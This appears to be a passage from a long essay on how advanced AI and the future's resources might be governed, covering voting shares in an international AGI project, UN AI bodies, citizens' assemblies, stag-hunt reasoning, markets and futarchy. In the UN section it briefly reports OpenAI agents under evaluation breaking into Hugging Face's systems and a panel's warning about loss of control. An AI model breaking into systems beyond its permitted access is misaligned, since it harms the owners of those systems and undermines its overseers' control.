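MacAskill and Hadshar favour fixed shares, initially weighted by each country's size, and acknowledge that the weights could become very disproportionate. They reject one country, one vote because it is unequal from the first day. Under that rule, a citizen of a country of 3.4 million people would have about 100 times the influence of an American. Fixed shares seem acceptable for a few years, since a country that doubled in size every year would create a gap of 32 to 1 after five years with one that didn't grow. The members would then have to revise the shares, and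 those that had gained from the old ones might refuse.

### Leaving most countries out

The nine founding countries in Forethought's proposal have roughly 760 million people, less than a tenth of the world's population. MacAskill and Hadshar call this "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" and defend it mainly as the only kind of international control that the United States might accept. That is a serious argument if the alternative is control by one country. But they also argue that the world would lose little by leaving most states out.

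Some writers measure representation in factors of ten. Going from one ruler to 100 million represented people is a gain of eight factors of ten, whereas going from hundreds of millions to 8 billion adds only about one. They also say that most beings who matter morally are future people, animals or digital minds, who would not be represented whether the decision included hundreds of millions of people or all 8 billion.

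This way of counting makes sense if the aim is to include a variety of moral views, because the first thousand people probably contribute more new ideas than the last billion. Even then, the founders' citizens are an unrepresentative sample of humanity, since they live mostly in rich countries with close ties to the United States. The method gives absurd results as a measure of who is entitled to a say, because a country that took the vote away from nine tenths of its citizens would lose only one order of magnitude. Under the all-affected principle, each person's claim to take part is no weaker when many others have already been included.

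MacAskill and Hadshar also cite a survey of people in 24 countries. According to Forethought, 64% thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join an AGI project. Wider membership could therefore bring in more support for authoritarian rule. But democracies let citizens with such opinions vote, and protect themselves with courts, rights and supermajorities. Respondents were also judging how to govern their own countries, so their answers are weaker evidence of what they would want from a world authority.

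Excluding governments is easier to defend than excluding people. A dictator's delegate may represent only the dictator, so admitting every state would not give all 8 billion people a voice. As Buchanan and Keohane argued, the consent of a state that abuses its citizens confers no legitimacy. This is a reason to exclude dictatorships, but the list of founders also leaves out India and Brazil, because Forethought chose the founders for their intelligence ties and their role in making chips. Excluded countries could receive money, access to AI and promises to respect their sovereignty, but their people would still have no say in what a superintelligence obeys.

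### The UN Charter

The founding of the UN, which van der Merwe and Hadshar examined in a research note, is a precedent for a small group writing rules that nearly every country later accepts. Fifty nations signed the Charter in San Francisco in June 1945, but the United States and Britain had done most of the drafting. Leo Pasvolsky of the US State Department began planning in 1939. By the end of 1943, the American draft had an assembly of all nations and a small council in which the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and China held vetoes.

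Those four powers agreed on most of the text in 1944 and could veto the changes that smaller countries proposed in San Francisco. Campaign groups won a commission on human rights and a mention of education, but they had no effect on the veto. Even with so much settled beforehand, the conference took two months, twice as long as MacAskill's convention would take.

Some form of veto in the UN Security Council was almost inevitable. The US Congress insisted on one, and an earlier Senate had already kept the United States out of the League of Nations. The Soviet Union would also have demanded one. France's veto, which it still holds eight decades later, depended more on chance. Churchill wanted another European power on the council to balance American influence, and others had to persuade France to accept the seat.

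Article 109 of the UN Charter provides for a general conference to review the text. Members expected to hold one in 1955, but it never took place. States have amended the Charter only five times, all between 1965 and 1973, to make room for a growing membership. Any amendment needs the approval of all five permanent members of the Security Council, so none of them can lose its veto without agreeing. Practice has changed more easily than the text. For example, members began to treat a permanent member's abstention as consent, and in 1971 the People's Republic of China took over the Chinese seat.

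Intelsat's interim agreements were stronger on this point because they obliged the United States to convene new negotiations. An Intelsat for AGI would have a deadline too, but the United States could veto any change to the treaty. If the deadline passed without agreement, the interim terms would presumably continue, and the United States would keep its 52%.

### The United Nations and AI in 2026

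In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI that are open to the whole world. One, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, meets for discussions for up to two days a year, according to Digital Watch's *Launch of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Delegations from 163 countries attended its first session, in Geneva in July 2026. The next is scheduled for May 2027 in New York, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

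According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs of the Geneva session found growing agreement on four points: AI could do much for development if countries build the capacity to use it; large gaps in computing power and skills persist; human rights, and especially children, need protection; and no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone. These points are hard to object to, but it is also hard to derive from them answers to long-run questions such as who should own a star system.

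The other body is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, according to IT-Online. The panel's first short brief concerned an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel warned that stopping these agents did not guarantee that people could control more capable ones. But its co-chairs chose to make no policy recommendations in their first annual report because they feared politicizing the evidence, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

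The Dialogue's claim to legitimacy is that every country may attend. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) points out that this openness also makes it harder for members to agree on anything substantial. Members also have very unequal power over AI. Tanner and colleagues cite the panel's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. They add that the General Assembly has so far authorized only one more session of the Dialogue.

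UN Security Council resolutions bind every member of the UN. In September 2026 the Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told it that labs in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone (Reuters, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026). At the same meeting, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned against letting international dialogue "drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). He had said in February that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). The United States can veto any Council resolution that would establish such governance.

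The US government is less hostile to smaller groups. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) describes US talks with allies about particular security threats, and Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips and AI, has 24 signatories. China is building a rival institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries have signed the agreement to establish it. These groups make a single coalition that includes both powers look less likely, though neither is a project to build AGI.

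UN Secretary-General António Guterres is still pressing for something broader. In November he asked countries to agree on a framework for managing AI risks within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). He also wants common baselines for the most advanced systems and independent oversight (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He is stepping down after ten years (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, 2026), so he will not be in office to see the result.

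The United States and China, which together have about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, have made a modest bilateral agreement. After their leaders met in Washington in September, they announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and scheduled talks on AI for November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*).

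## Citizens' assemblies chosen by lot

International bodies mostly hear from governments, so people who live under a dictatorship, or whose country is outside the coalition, may have nobody to speak for them. A citizens' assembly would consult ordinary people directly. Its members are chosen by lot to match the population, and they hear evidence, deliberate, and recommend or decide. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* reports that the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, had counted almost 600 assemblies by November 2021, on subjects from drug policy to abortion. Ireland and British Columbia have used them on constitutional questions, and France on climate policy.

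### How the lottery works

Organizers usually begin by inviting thousands of people at random. Those willing to take part give details such as their age, sex, education and home region, and the organizers draw the members from this pool in a second lottery. Over several weeks the members hear from experts and question them. They do most of their work in small groups, where a facilitator tries to give everyone a chance to speak. The whole assembly then votes on recommendations.

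The second lottery normally has quotas, because chance alone can easily leave a minority out of a small assembly. If a minority makes up 1% of the population, there is a 22% chance (0.99 to the power 150) that a random group of 150 will include nobody from it. With 1,000 members the chance would be about 0.004%, but discussion among so many people is harder and costs more. Chance also affects how many seats larger parts of the population get. If half the population are women, a random group of 150 will include between 63 and 87 women about 19 times in 20.

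Quotas also correct for some groups accepting invitations more often than others. Suppose 40% of adults have degrees, and organizers invite 10,000 people to fill 150 seats. If 6% of the graduates and 2% of the others accept, the pool will contain 240 graduates and 120 others. A draw without quotas would give graduates about two thirds of the seats. A quota gives them 60 seats and everyone else 90, which matches their shares of the population.

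Quotas make volunteers' chances of selection unequal. In this example, a graduate who volunteers has a 25% chance of a seat, and a non-graduate has a 75% chance. Using several quotas at once can widen the gap. A young farmer who doubts climate change may be almost certain of a place, while a retired teacher in the capital has hardly any chance. Organizers can also set quotas only for traits they measure. The 2% of non-graduates who say yes probably have more free time, or more interest in politics, than the 98% who don't.

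### The case for ordinary people

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, has made the best-known case for assemblies chosen by lot. In *Democratic Reason* (2013) she argued that a group's success depends heavily on its cognitive diversity, meaning how differently its members think. She drew on a model by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which each person tries to improve a solution with their own methods and gets stuck when those methods yield no further improvement. People with the same training tend to get stuck in the same place, but in a mixed group somebody can usually find another improvement. Elections tend to select confident, educated and well-connected people, so a lottery should produce a more varied group.

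Page also has an exact formula for estimates. The squared error of a group's average guess equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their guesses. If the right answer is 10 and two people guess 4 and 14, their average squared error is 26 and the variance is 25, so the squared error of their average guess, 9, is only 1. More variety doesn't always help, because a new member who guesses wildly raises the average error as well as the variance. The mathematician Abigail Thompson has argued that the Hong–Page theorem is close to trivial and has little bearing on real groups. Both results also assume that there is a right answer, and the question of who should own a star system may not have one. A mixed group would still be more likely to notice whom a proposal would hurt.

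Landemore's other main argument is that assembly members can support a policy that costs money now and brings benefits in forty years, because they serve only once and have no donors to repay or election to win. Elected politicians find that hard, as the record on disaster spending shows. The drawback is that nobody can vote the members out if they choose badly.

Assemblies may also give a better idea of what people want than polls do. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports five differently worded national polls from 2026, in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites another figure, 63% in favour of pausing AI development and data centre construction until safeguards are in place. An assembly would have weeks to consider which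 models a pause should cover, how long it should last and what its members would give up for it, which most of the people polled had presumably not done.

### A stag hunt

In September 2026 Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and former digital minister, proposed a world citizens' assembly on the pace of frontier AI (the most advanced models). Eleven days earlier Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for slower progress, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk had agreed. But Landemore and Tang argue in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) that the companies cannot stop the race by agreeing with one another. Washington and Beijing each fear that restraint would give the other an advantage, and American companies and officials use that fear as their main argument against binding rules.

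Landemore and Tang think the AI race is closer to a stag hunt, a situation named after a parable of Rousseau's, than to a prisoner's dilemma, as many people call it. If it were a prisoner's dilemma, each side would do better by racing whatever the other did, and only an outside force could stop them. In a stag hunt, the hunters can catch a stag only if every one of them stays at his post, but any of them can leave and catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. All of them would rather have the stag, so a hunter goes after the hare only if he stops trusting the rest. In the AI race, the stag is progress slow enough to be made safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

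Suppose a share of the stag is worth 4, a hare 3 and going home hungry 0. If a hunter thinks there is a probability *p* that all the others will stay, he can expect 4*p* from staying and 3 from taking a hare, so he should stay only if *p* is above 75%. One partner who is 95% reliable is good enough. With six such partners acting independently, the chance that all of them stay is about 74%, so he should take the hare. The whole party might then go home with hares even though everyone would have preferred a share of the stag.

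The remedy is to give each side good reason to trust the others, which Landemore and Tang call assurance. They say it requires verification and a witness all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let independent evaluators see their systems much as employees do. But the companies would engage these evaluators and set the risk thresholds themselves, so a rival company would have little reason to rely on the results, and a rival government even less. Landemore and Tang want a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of the companies and national governments.

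The argument depends on whether the players prefer the stag, which here means that everyone waits, to winning the race alone. If winning alone were worth 5, a company or country would race even if it were certain that the others would wait. President Trump seems to see it that way. Hendrix reports that he rejected calls for a slowdown in September because "whoever wins AI, wins". Landemore and Tang would reply that a lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. They may be right, but in that case Trump is mistaken about the danger of winning, and a witness who vouched for China's conduct would not correct that mistake.

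It is also unclear what a few hundred laypeople could witness. They could not inspect a training run themselves, but they could hire the evaluators and set the thresholds, which would remove the conflict of interest that worries Landemore and Tang. The Chinese and US governments would still have to believe that members from the other country could speak freely.

A month earlier, Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* had described a broader plan. If there were a few years to spare, she would hold assemblies in as many countries as possible, ideally with local referendums, and end with a global assembly. Because time may be short, she now proposes to start with a worldwide consultation by AI chatbots, which could produce a draft constitution for AI within months. People would then improve the draft in an online deliberation, and the global assembly could ratify, amend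 or replace it. She wants the UN to convene the assembly so that technology companies do not end up owning a process they began. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) had already recommended choosing citizens by lot to govern AI.

### Two global assemblies

The first citizens' assembly with members from all over the world met online between October and December 2021 to discuss how humanity could address the climate and ecological crisis "in a fair and effective way". The organizers drew 100 points on the globe by lot, using a NASA database of population density (Global Assembly, *The Core Assembly*). Local organizations found candidates near each point by knocking on doors and approaching people in the street, and the organizers chose among them by age, gender, education and views on climate change (Carnegie Endowment, 2023). About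 60% of the members came from Asia, and 70% lived on $10 a day or less (UNA-UK). Both shares are far higher than at most international meetings.

A hundred seats are still very few for the whole world, about one for every 80 million people. A country of 40 million had a 61% chance of getting no seat. The organizers hope to draw 1,000 points in future, which would cut that chance to below 1%.

The Global Assembly's 2021 Core Assembly met 20 times for a total of 68 hours, with 98 participants and a support team of more than 50, according to its *Facilitation Guide of the 2021 Core Assembly*. Independent groups around the world also ran community assemblies using the organizers' standard toolkit, and the organizers used the results in a report in early 2022, according to Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation.

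*Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023) evaluates the project and is often critical of it, although Nicole Curato had chaired one of its advisory committees. Members had diverse backgrounds but expressed a much narrower range of opinions. Few statements in the small groups questioned whether climate change was real, although 32% of members did not consider it a crisis, according to UNA-UK. Few statements challenged economic growth either. The evidence may have persuaded some doubters, but Curato and colleagues also point to the influence of experts on what members discussed.

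Some members treated the facilitators as teachers and one another as classmates. The experts' talks were recorded, so members had little opportunity to challenge them. English was the common language, and the quality of translation varied. Some members had power cuts, and others lived in places where travelling to an evening session was dangerous.

In November, members presented proposals at COP26, the UN climate conference in Glasgow. They ratified their final declaration on 18 December, five weeks after the conference ended. Curato and colleagues credit the assembly with drawing attention to a new way of making decisions and inspiring some members to act on climate change at home, but find that it struggled to influence the negotiations.

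Its successor, on food and climate, had government backing. Brazil, which held the presidency of the COP30 climate talks, set up a "Citizens' Track" with the organizers' support, according to Global Citizens' Assembly's *Global assemblies*. The assembly had 105 paid members from about 60 countries and met for 42 hours between January and March 2026. The organizers gave a few extra places to regions threatened by climate change, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Climate and food from a global perspective*. This was a small concession to the all-affected principle, since it gave more influence to people with more at stake.

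Members agreed on 22 "calls to action". Democracy Without Borders, a group that supports global democracy, praises the assembly for combining scientists' presentations with farmers' and fishers' knowledge of how climate change affects harvests. The organizers shared the results with policymakers and journalists during London Climate Action Week in June. One member, Anna Mbabazi, took the discussion back to her village in Uganda. But no government had to answer the recommendations, let alone adopt them. A world assembly on AI would need a stronger arrangement, such as a promise from the companies and governments concerned to reply in public by a fixed date.

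### Deferring to strangers

The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that if citizens' assemblies made binding decisions, everyone else would have to defer to them blindly. Members' opinions resemble the public's at first, but an assembly is meant to change opinions through evidence and argument, so its members may no longer think like the public by the end. If they then choose something that most of the public rejects, outsiders must obey a decision that nobody has persuaded them to accept. An outsider can't assume that she would have changed her mind if she had taken part, because assemblies often split and she doesn't know which side she would have taken.

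Voters also defer to legislators, and few read the bills, but they can choose a party whose views they broadly share and vote it out later. Lafont doesn't object to assemblies that advise, or that start a wider debate by showing where informed opinion differs from public opinion. Referendums of the kind Landemore wants would also let everyone take part in the final decision, although most voters wouldn't have heard the evidence either.

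Another reply is that lotteries treat people as equals because anyone may get a turn. Someone in a small town might, but if a world assembly drew 1,000 new members every year, a person who lived for 80 years would have about one chance in 100,000 of serving. People also can't take turns at a decision that only one assembly gets to make, such as the first division of the stars.

Organizers can influence an assembly without telling anyone how to vote. According to Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly process*, a committee of nine experts chose the question and prepared the information booklet for the 2021 assembly. The question presupposed a crisis. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe recommends that members of citizens' assemblies be able to influence the agenda and comment on any legislation that results from their work. Curato and colleagues also want a more democratic way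 to set the agenda.

This problem is worse for AI, because the companies know the most about their own systems. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a social license for transformative AI* proposes a council of 100 representative Americans who would serve for two years and choose three constitutions for AI systems. Experts from government and industry would prepare their three months of training. AI companies would supply some of the constitutions, and the council could not draft its own. The council would be harder to steer if it could call its own witnesses and reject every constitution offered.

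Even a fair lottery and a balanced agenda would not show that a few hundred people may bind eight billion. A good sample can indicate what the world would think after hearing the evidence, but that doesn't mean the world has authorized the people in it to act on its behalf. Landemore accepts this limit. Her constitution for AI would have the same kind of force as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which governments do some harm to their reputations by violating. She adds that those who refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or supplies of chips. But only governments and companies could impose such penalties, so the assembly would depend on the same institutions it was supposed to guide.

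She also concedes that an early draft based on users of AI chatbots might represent humanity badly. She replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations corrected them instead of throwing them out. This is a good defence of a text that people can still amend, but it would not justify giving that text to a superintelligence that would never allow another amendment.

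One response is to narrow the assemblies' role. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* (2026) recommends them for stating a society's values and the risks it will accept, and for judging afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. They could also set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency. Specialists would diagnose technical failures, which requires speed and sometimes secret information, and officials would choose the immediate response. Under this division, an assembly could decide how much risk from AI development is acceptable, but not whether a particular training run exceeds it. Questions about the ownership of space and the rights of digital minds suit an assembly better, because they depend more on values and rarely need an answer within days.

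An assembly might also meet too soon. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement* compares the risk to holding a world climate assembly in the early 1970s, after which people might have thought the question was settled. Setting a date for a second assembly would reduce that danger.

### Assemblies on AI

Taiwan has gone furthest in turning an assembly's advice on AI into law. In 2024 the government texted 200,000 random numbers to ask what to do about scam advertisements that used AI to impersonate well-known people. Thousands volunteered, and the government chose 447 of them by lot to match the population. They met online in groups of about ten, and Tang recalls that a member had to convince the rest of the group before an idea could go further. According to *Cyber Ambassador*, Tang's own website, they proposed labeling unsigned advertisements as probable scams, making platforms liable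 for losses from unsolicited deepfakes, and slowing down services that did not comply.

About 85% of the members supported the package, and the rest said they could live with it. A law followed with support from several parties, and within a year impersonation advertisements had fallen by 94%, according to Tang, who helped to run the process. Other causes may have contributed to the fall, but the assembly plainly had an effect. It had two advantages that a world assembly on superintelligence would lack: hardly anyone defends scam advertisements, and a legislature was ready to act.

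Meta has also held online discussions on generative AI, in 2023 and 2024, each with more than 1,000 people from several countries. An earlier one, on harassment in virtual reality, had nearly 6,500 participants. Landemore calls them "one-off pilots" and wants Meta to create a permanent institution. She and the philosopher John Tasioulas have also proposed a worldwide citizens' assembly to join or replace the appointed members of OpenAI's board, according to Democracy Without Borders. This would give ordinary people direct power over a leading developer, but only if OpenAI or a government agreed to it, and it would not stop rival companies from racing to develop AI.

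Most of the activity in 2026 has been preparation or looser consultation. Engaged California, a state platform, is running a public deliberation on AI and work (Gardels, *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It’s Too Late*). Any Californian can join, so the participants may not match the state's population. Internationally, the Citizens' Track on AI campaign is calling for the UN's Global Dialogue to include local assemblies and a global deliberation. It published its plans in July and was still designing a toolkit for the local assemblies in September. Connected by Data, which runs the campaign's secretariat for now, outlined several options in its *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024), including local discussions around the world that follow a common plan.

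The assembly on food and climate took about six months from the lottery for locations to its final recommendations. If technical progress were ten times faster than usual, about five years' worth of change would happen in that time. A permanent assembly, with members already trained and evaluators already at work, could answer much faster, but nobody has set one up for AI.

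## Markets, decision markets and shareholding

Markets need less preparation than a citizens' assembly, which needs someone to convene it and someone to carry out its decisions. Billions of people already own and trade things under laws that courts enforce. Owners could settle a civilization's priorities by trading their property, including star systems. Governments could use betting markets to predict which policies would work. Investors around the world could buy shares in the company that builds AGI and vote on what it does.

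### Prices and first claims

Goldstein and Salib defend markets the same way they defend democracy, by asking whether the standard arguments would survive advanced AI. One such argument, from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people who could not put most of it into words. A commuter may not know what a quiet carriage is worth to her until a railway offers one at a price. AI could help a central planner process information, but Goldstein and Salib doubt that it could draw out this knowledge without prices. They may underrate a superintelligence, which might predict many people's choices without offering them anything for sale. But they add that even a perfect planner could not improve on a perfect market, because such a market leaves no way to make one person better off without making another worse off.

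Real markets fall short of this when, for example, one owner controls too much. MacAskill worries that whoever first reaches the resources of space will keep them indefinitely. Goldstein and Salib reply that early owners seldom stay dominant, because they sell to people who can use a resource better, and hoarding it encourages others to invent substitutes. Standard Oil and U.S. Steel once had huge leads, but neither dominates its world market today. Goldstein and Salib would therefore hand out clear, medium-sized property rights in space, even on a first-come basis, rather than hold space in common or divide it equally among everyone.

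Standard Oil lost its position partly because the US government broke it up, and there may be no government strong enough to break up the owner of a galaxy. Inventors can find substitutes for oil, but not for matter and energy in general. Trade can put resources in more productive hands without making the original claim any fairer. A company that claimed 1,000 star systems and sold 900 of them would still have the other 100, plus the proceeds from the sale.

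### When owners have nothing to trade

MacAskill and Moorhouse raised the problem that some owners might not trade at all. Suppose two civilizations hold 90 and 10 of the 100 galaxies within reach. Each wants as many as possible, values every galaxy equally, and does not mind when it gets them. One can gain a galaxy only if the other loses one, so the first division is final. Few people value houses or meals this way, but someone who wanted to create as many happy lives as possible might well value galaxies this way.

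Goldstein and Salib answer that the total is not fixed. One civilization could specialize in propulsion and the other in turning matter into computers. More of the universe moves out of reach every year, so faster ships would let both sides reach resources they would otherwise lose. Later inventions could also get more out of the same galaxies. This is a good reply to the claim that trade would stop, but a weaker reply to the concern about fairness. If the two sides started with 90 and 10, and cooperation raised the total value from 100 to 120, splitting the gain equally would leave them with 100 and 20. The weaker side's share would rise from 10% to about 17%.

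Owners with different moral views could also compromise on how to use what they have. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), by Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor, describes one owner who cares only about pleasure and another who cares only about freedom. Each controls a galaxy and could give the other much of what it wants while giving up little. Even if both achieved 99.999% of what they could want in both galaxies, each would only double what it could have had alone. A hundredfold gain would require a society that was nearly ideal by the standards of a hundred different moralities.

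In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) consider trade combined with partial agreement about morality a more plausible route to a very good future than full agreement, though their main worry about this route is extortion. Someone who cares deeply about suffering is vulnerable to anyone who threatens to cause it, and an unregulated market would reward such threats.

### Goods that everyone values a little

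Larger gains are possible if people share some goals, even weakly. In *Moral public goods*, Paul Christiano imagines a kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble is 10,000 times as rich as a peasant, and cares as much about himself as about all the peasants together. A coin does a peasant 10,000 times as much good as it does a noble, but the noble cares only a millionth as much about any one peasant as about himself, so he values the peasant's gain at only a hundredth of his own loss. If a tax takes one coin from every noble and gives it to the peasants, each noble loses one coin and the peasants gain a thousand, which he values ten times as much as the coin he lost. All the nobles would therefore vote for the tax, even though none of them would give to charity on his own.

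Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor call something a moral public good if many people want it to exist for moral reasons, whether or not they benefit from it. They apply the idea to a future society of 10 billion people with $100 trillion to spend. Each person gets √*x* units of satisfaction from spending *x* dollars on basic goods and 0.025 units from each dollar spent on a private project, such as simulations of themselves. Each dollar that anyone spends on a shared moral goal gives every person 5 trillionths of a unit.

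| Who controls the money | Basic goods | Private projects | Shared goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| Everyone equally, acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Everyone equally, acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

The last row differs so much because a person who agrees to give one dollar if everyone else does too gets $10 billion spent on the shared goal. She values that at 0.05, twice as much as a dollar spent on her own project.

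Without enforcement, everyone would rather let the others pay. A contract that takes effect only if all 10 billion people sign would fail if one person refused. If 90% were enough, each person would have little reason to sign, because the contract would probably succeed or fail regardless. People might even alter their own minds to stop caring about the goal, so that nobody would ask them to contribute. Forethought concludes that the best approach is to spread wealth widely and keep governments that can tax people for goals they vote for. The proposal therefore relies on elected governments, which have their own reasons to provide public goods.

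The result also depends on what people want. If they always devoted a fixed share of their budget to moral causes, as many seem to do today, coordination would make no difference. They might also share a bad goal, such as punishing wrongdoers excessively, in which case better coordination would do more harm.

### A trillion dollars in 500 years

Markets also give little weight to distant losses. At an interest rate of 3% a year, a loss of $1 trillion in 500 years counts as only about $380,000 today, because $380,000 invested now would grow to about $1 trillion by then. A company that discounted losses at this rate would refuse to spend $1 million today to prevent that loss.

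This makes some sense, because the company could invest the $380,000 and leave later generations enough to cover the loss. But nobody has to set up such a fund, and few funds would survive for five centuries. Money also can't compensate people for extinction, or for living under a government they can never remove.

Goldstein and Salib imagine investors with lifespans of millennia, who might care more about such losses. Nobody can test this on real people yet, but a rough calculation shows how much more they might care. Economists often explain interest rates as the sum of impatience and an allowance for growth, since an extra dollar matters less to people who will be richer. If impatience accounts for one of the three percentage points and growth for the other two, owners with no impatience would still discount at 2%. They would count the trillion-dollar loss as about $50 million, which is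 130 times as much as before but only 0.005% of the loss. If AI sped up growth, the rate could rise instead. At a lasting rate of 10%, the loss would count as less than a millionth of a cent.

Long-lived owners would also protect mainly what they expected to use themselves. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge this, and point out that such owners would still pay for inventions because they would live to enjoy the resulting growth. That is plausible for research, but it would not give the owners a reason to protect the rights of digital minds created 500 years from now.

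### Voting on values, betting on beliefs

A decision market is one whose prices estimate how a stated measure would turn out if a government adopted a given policy. It doesn't need farsighted owners, because politicians choose the measure and can give the future as much weight in it as they like. In *Futarchy*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes a form of government based on such markets. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, perhaps GDP adjusted for health, leisure, inequality and the environment. If speculators' trades clearly indicated that a proposal would raise that measure, the proposal would become law.

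Suppose a parliament is considering a tax on AI profits and measures welfare on a scale from 0 to 100. Traders buy and sell contracts that will pay $1 for each point on the scale in ten years. In one market, trades stand only if the tax passes, and the price settles at $62. In the other, trades stand only if the tax fails, and the price settles at $58. Traders expect the country to do better with the tax, so it becomes law. Everyone in the second market gets their money back. If welfare is at 66 ten years later, someone who bought a contract at $62 makes $4.

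Few people would leave money in a contract for ten years without interest. Hanson's paper *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* suggests paying out in shares of an index fund, which grow in value in the meantime.

Hanson argues that these markets reward knowledge rather than confidence. People who know little lose money and stop trading, while anyone who notices a mistake in the price can profit by correcting it. He points out that racetrack odds have beaten racing experts, and that betting markets at Hewlett-Packard predicted printer sales more accurately than the company's official forecasts. People could check those predictions within months, but a decision about the long-run future might take centuries to judge.

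### Prediction and causation

Prices in a decision market can accurately forecast what will follow a decision and still mislead the people making it, because they don't isolate what the decision would cause. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, by the blogger Dynomight, gives the example of Tesla's board considering whether to fire Elon Musk. Traders might think that a new chief executive would do slightly better, but they have also heard a rumour that the chair hates Musk and wants to ruin him. If she fired him, that would suggest that the rumour was true and that she would go on to damage the company. The market whose trades count only if Musk is fired would therefore show a lower share price, even though firing him would in itself raise it.

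Simply letting the market make the decision does not help. Dynomight imagines two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a trick coin that always lands heads, and otherwise always lands tails. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 for heads, but only the coin with the higher price gets flipped, and buyers of the other get refunds. Given what is known so far, coin A is the better choice. But traders expect to learn the truth about coin B before the market closes. If it always lands heads, its price will rise, and they will win. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse, and they will get their money back. They will therefore pay more for coin B than for coin A. Bolton Bailey ran this example as a real market, and traders did pay more for coin B, although the prices were right by the time the market closed.

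Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that these prices mislead, but he attributes the bias to information that comes out after traders set a price and before someone decides. He would let insiders trade, announce decisions just before making them, and include "wait" as an option whenever the timing is uncertain. This seems workable for a parliament that votes on a fixed day. It is harder for decisions about AI, because the insiders would be employees of AI companies, who would profit from secrets they had kept from the public.

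Another remedy is to make some decisions at random and settle bets only on those, just as medical trials give a drug to randomly chosen patients to learn what it does. A city could do this with bus routes, but no sane government would decide at random whether to release a superintelligence. Traders who correctly predicted extinction could also never collect their winnings, so prices would tend to reflect only the futures in which people survive.

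### Manipulation and the choice of measure

Rich traders could also try to buy the answer they want. Hanson's *Response to Suri Re Futarchy* argues that such attempts would make prices more accurate, since a manipulator offers easy profits to anyone who bets against him. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) only partly supports him. In an experiment on 817 markets on the website Manifold, the researchers randomly raised each market's price by five percentage points, lowered it by five or left it alone. Other traders reversed part of the change, mostly within the first week, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. Markets with more traders were harder to move. Hanson's argument assumes that traders expect manipulation, and the traders in this experiment did not know it was happening. Still, a lasting shift of even a point or two could decide the choice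 between two similar policies.

The essay *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes a threat that would work even if market prices were accurate. A supplier demands $500,000 from an organization for something worth $100,000, and threatens to withdraw its services if the organization refuses. Refusing would then do more harm than paying, so accurate prices would favor paying. An AI company could use the same tactic by threatening to leave a country that taxed it. The essay suggests having human reviewers reject such proposals before trading starts, but those reviewers would then hold much of the power that the market was supposed to replace. One reader replied that traders would value giving in less than the essay assumes, because doing so once would invite further demands.

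Whoever defines the measure has even more power. Hanson suggests in a footnote that a country might give each foreigner 10% of a citizen's weight, and allies, likely immigrants and "possible children" 50%. A legislature elected by citizens alone would choose those numbers. Futarchy doesn't avoid disputes about who counts, but it would at least force the legislature to write down its answer. Officials might also learn to improve the statistic without improving people's lives, a risk that *Issues with Futarchy* lists first.

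### Trials

The best-documented trial took place in 2025 at Optimism, a cryptocurrency network that gives grants to software projects. According to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, 430 forecasters traded with play money on how much each of 22 projects would increase users' deposits on the network over 84 days. The five projects with the highest forecasts each won a grant. Optimism's usual grants council separately ranked the same 22 projects.

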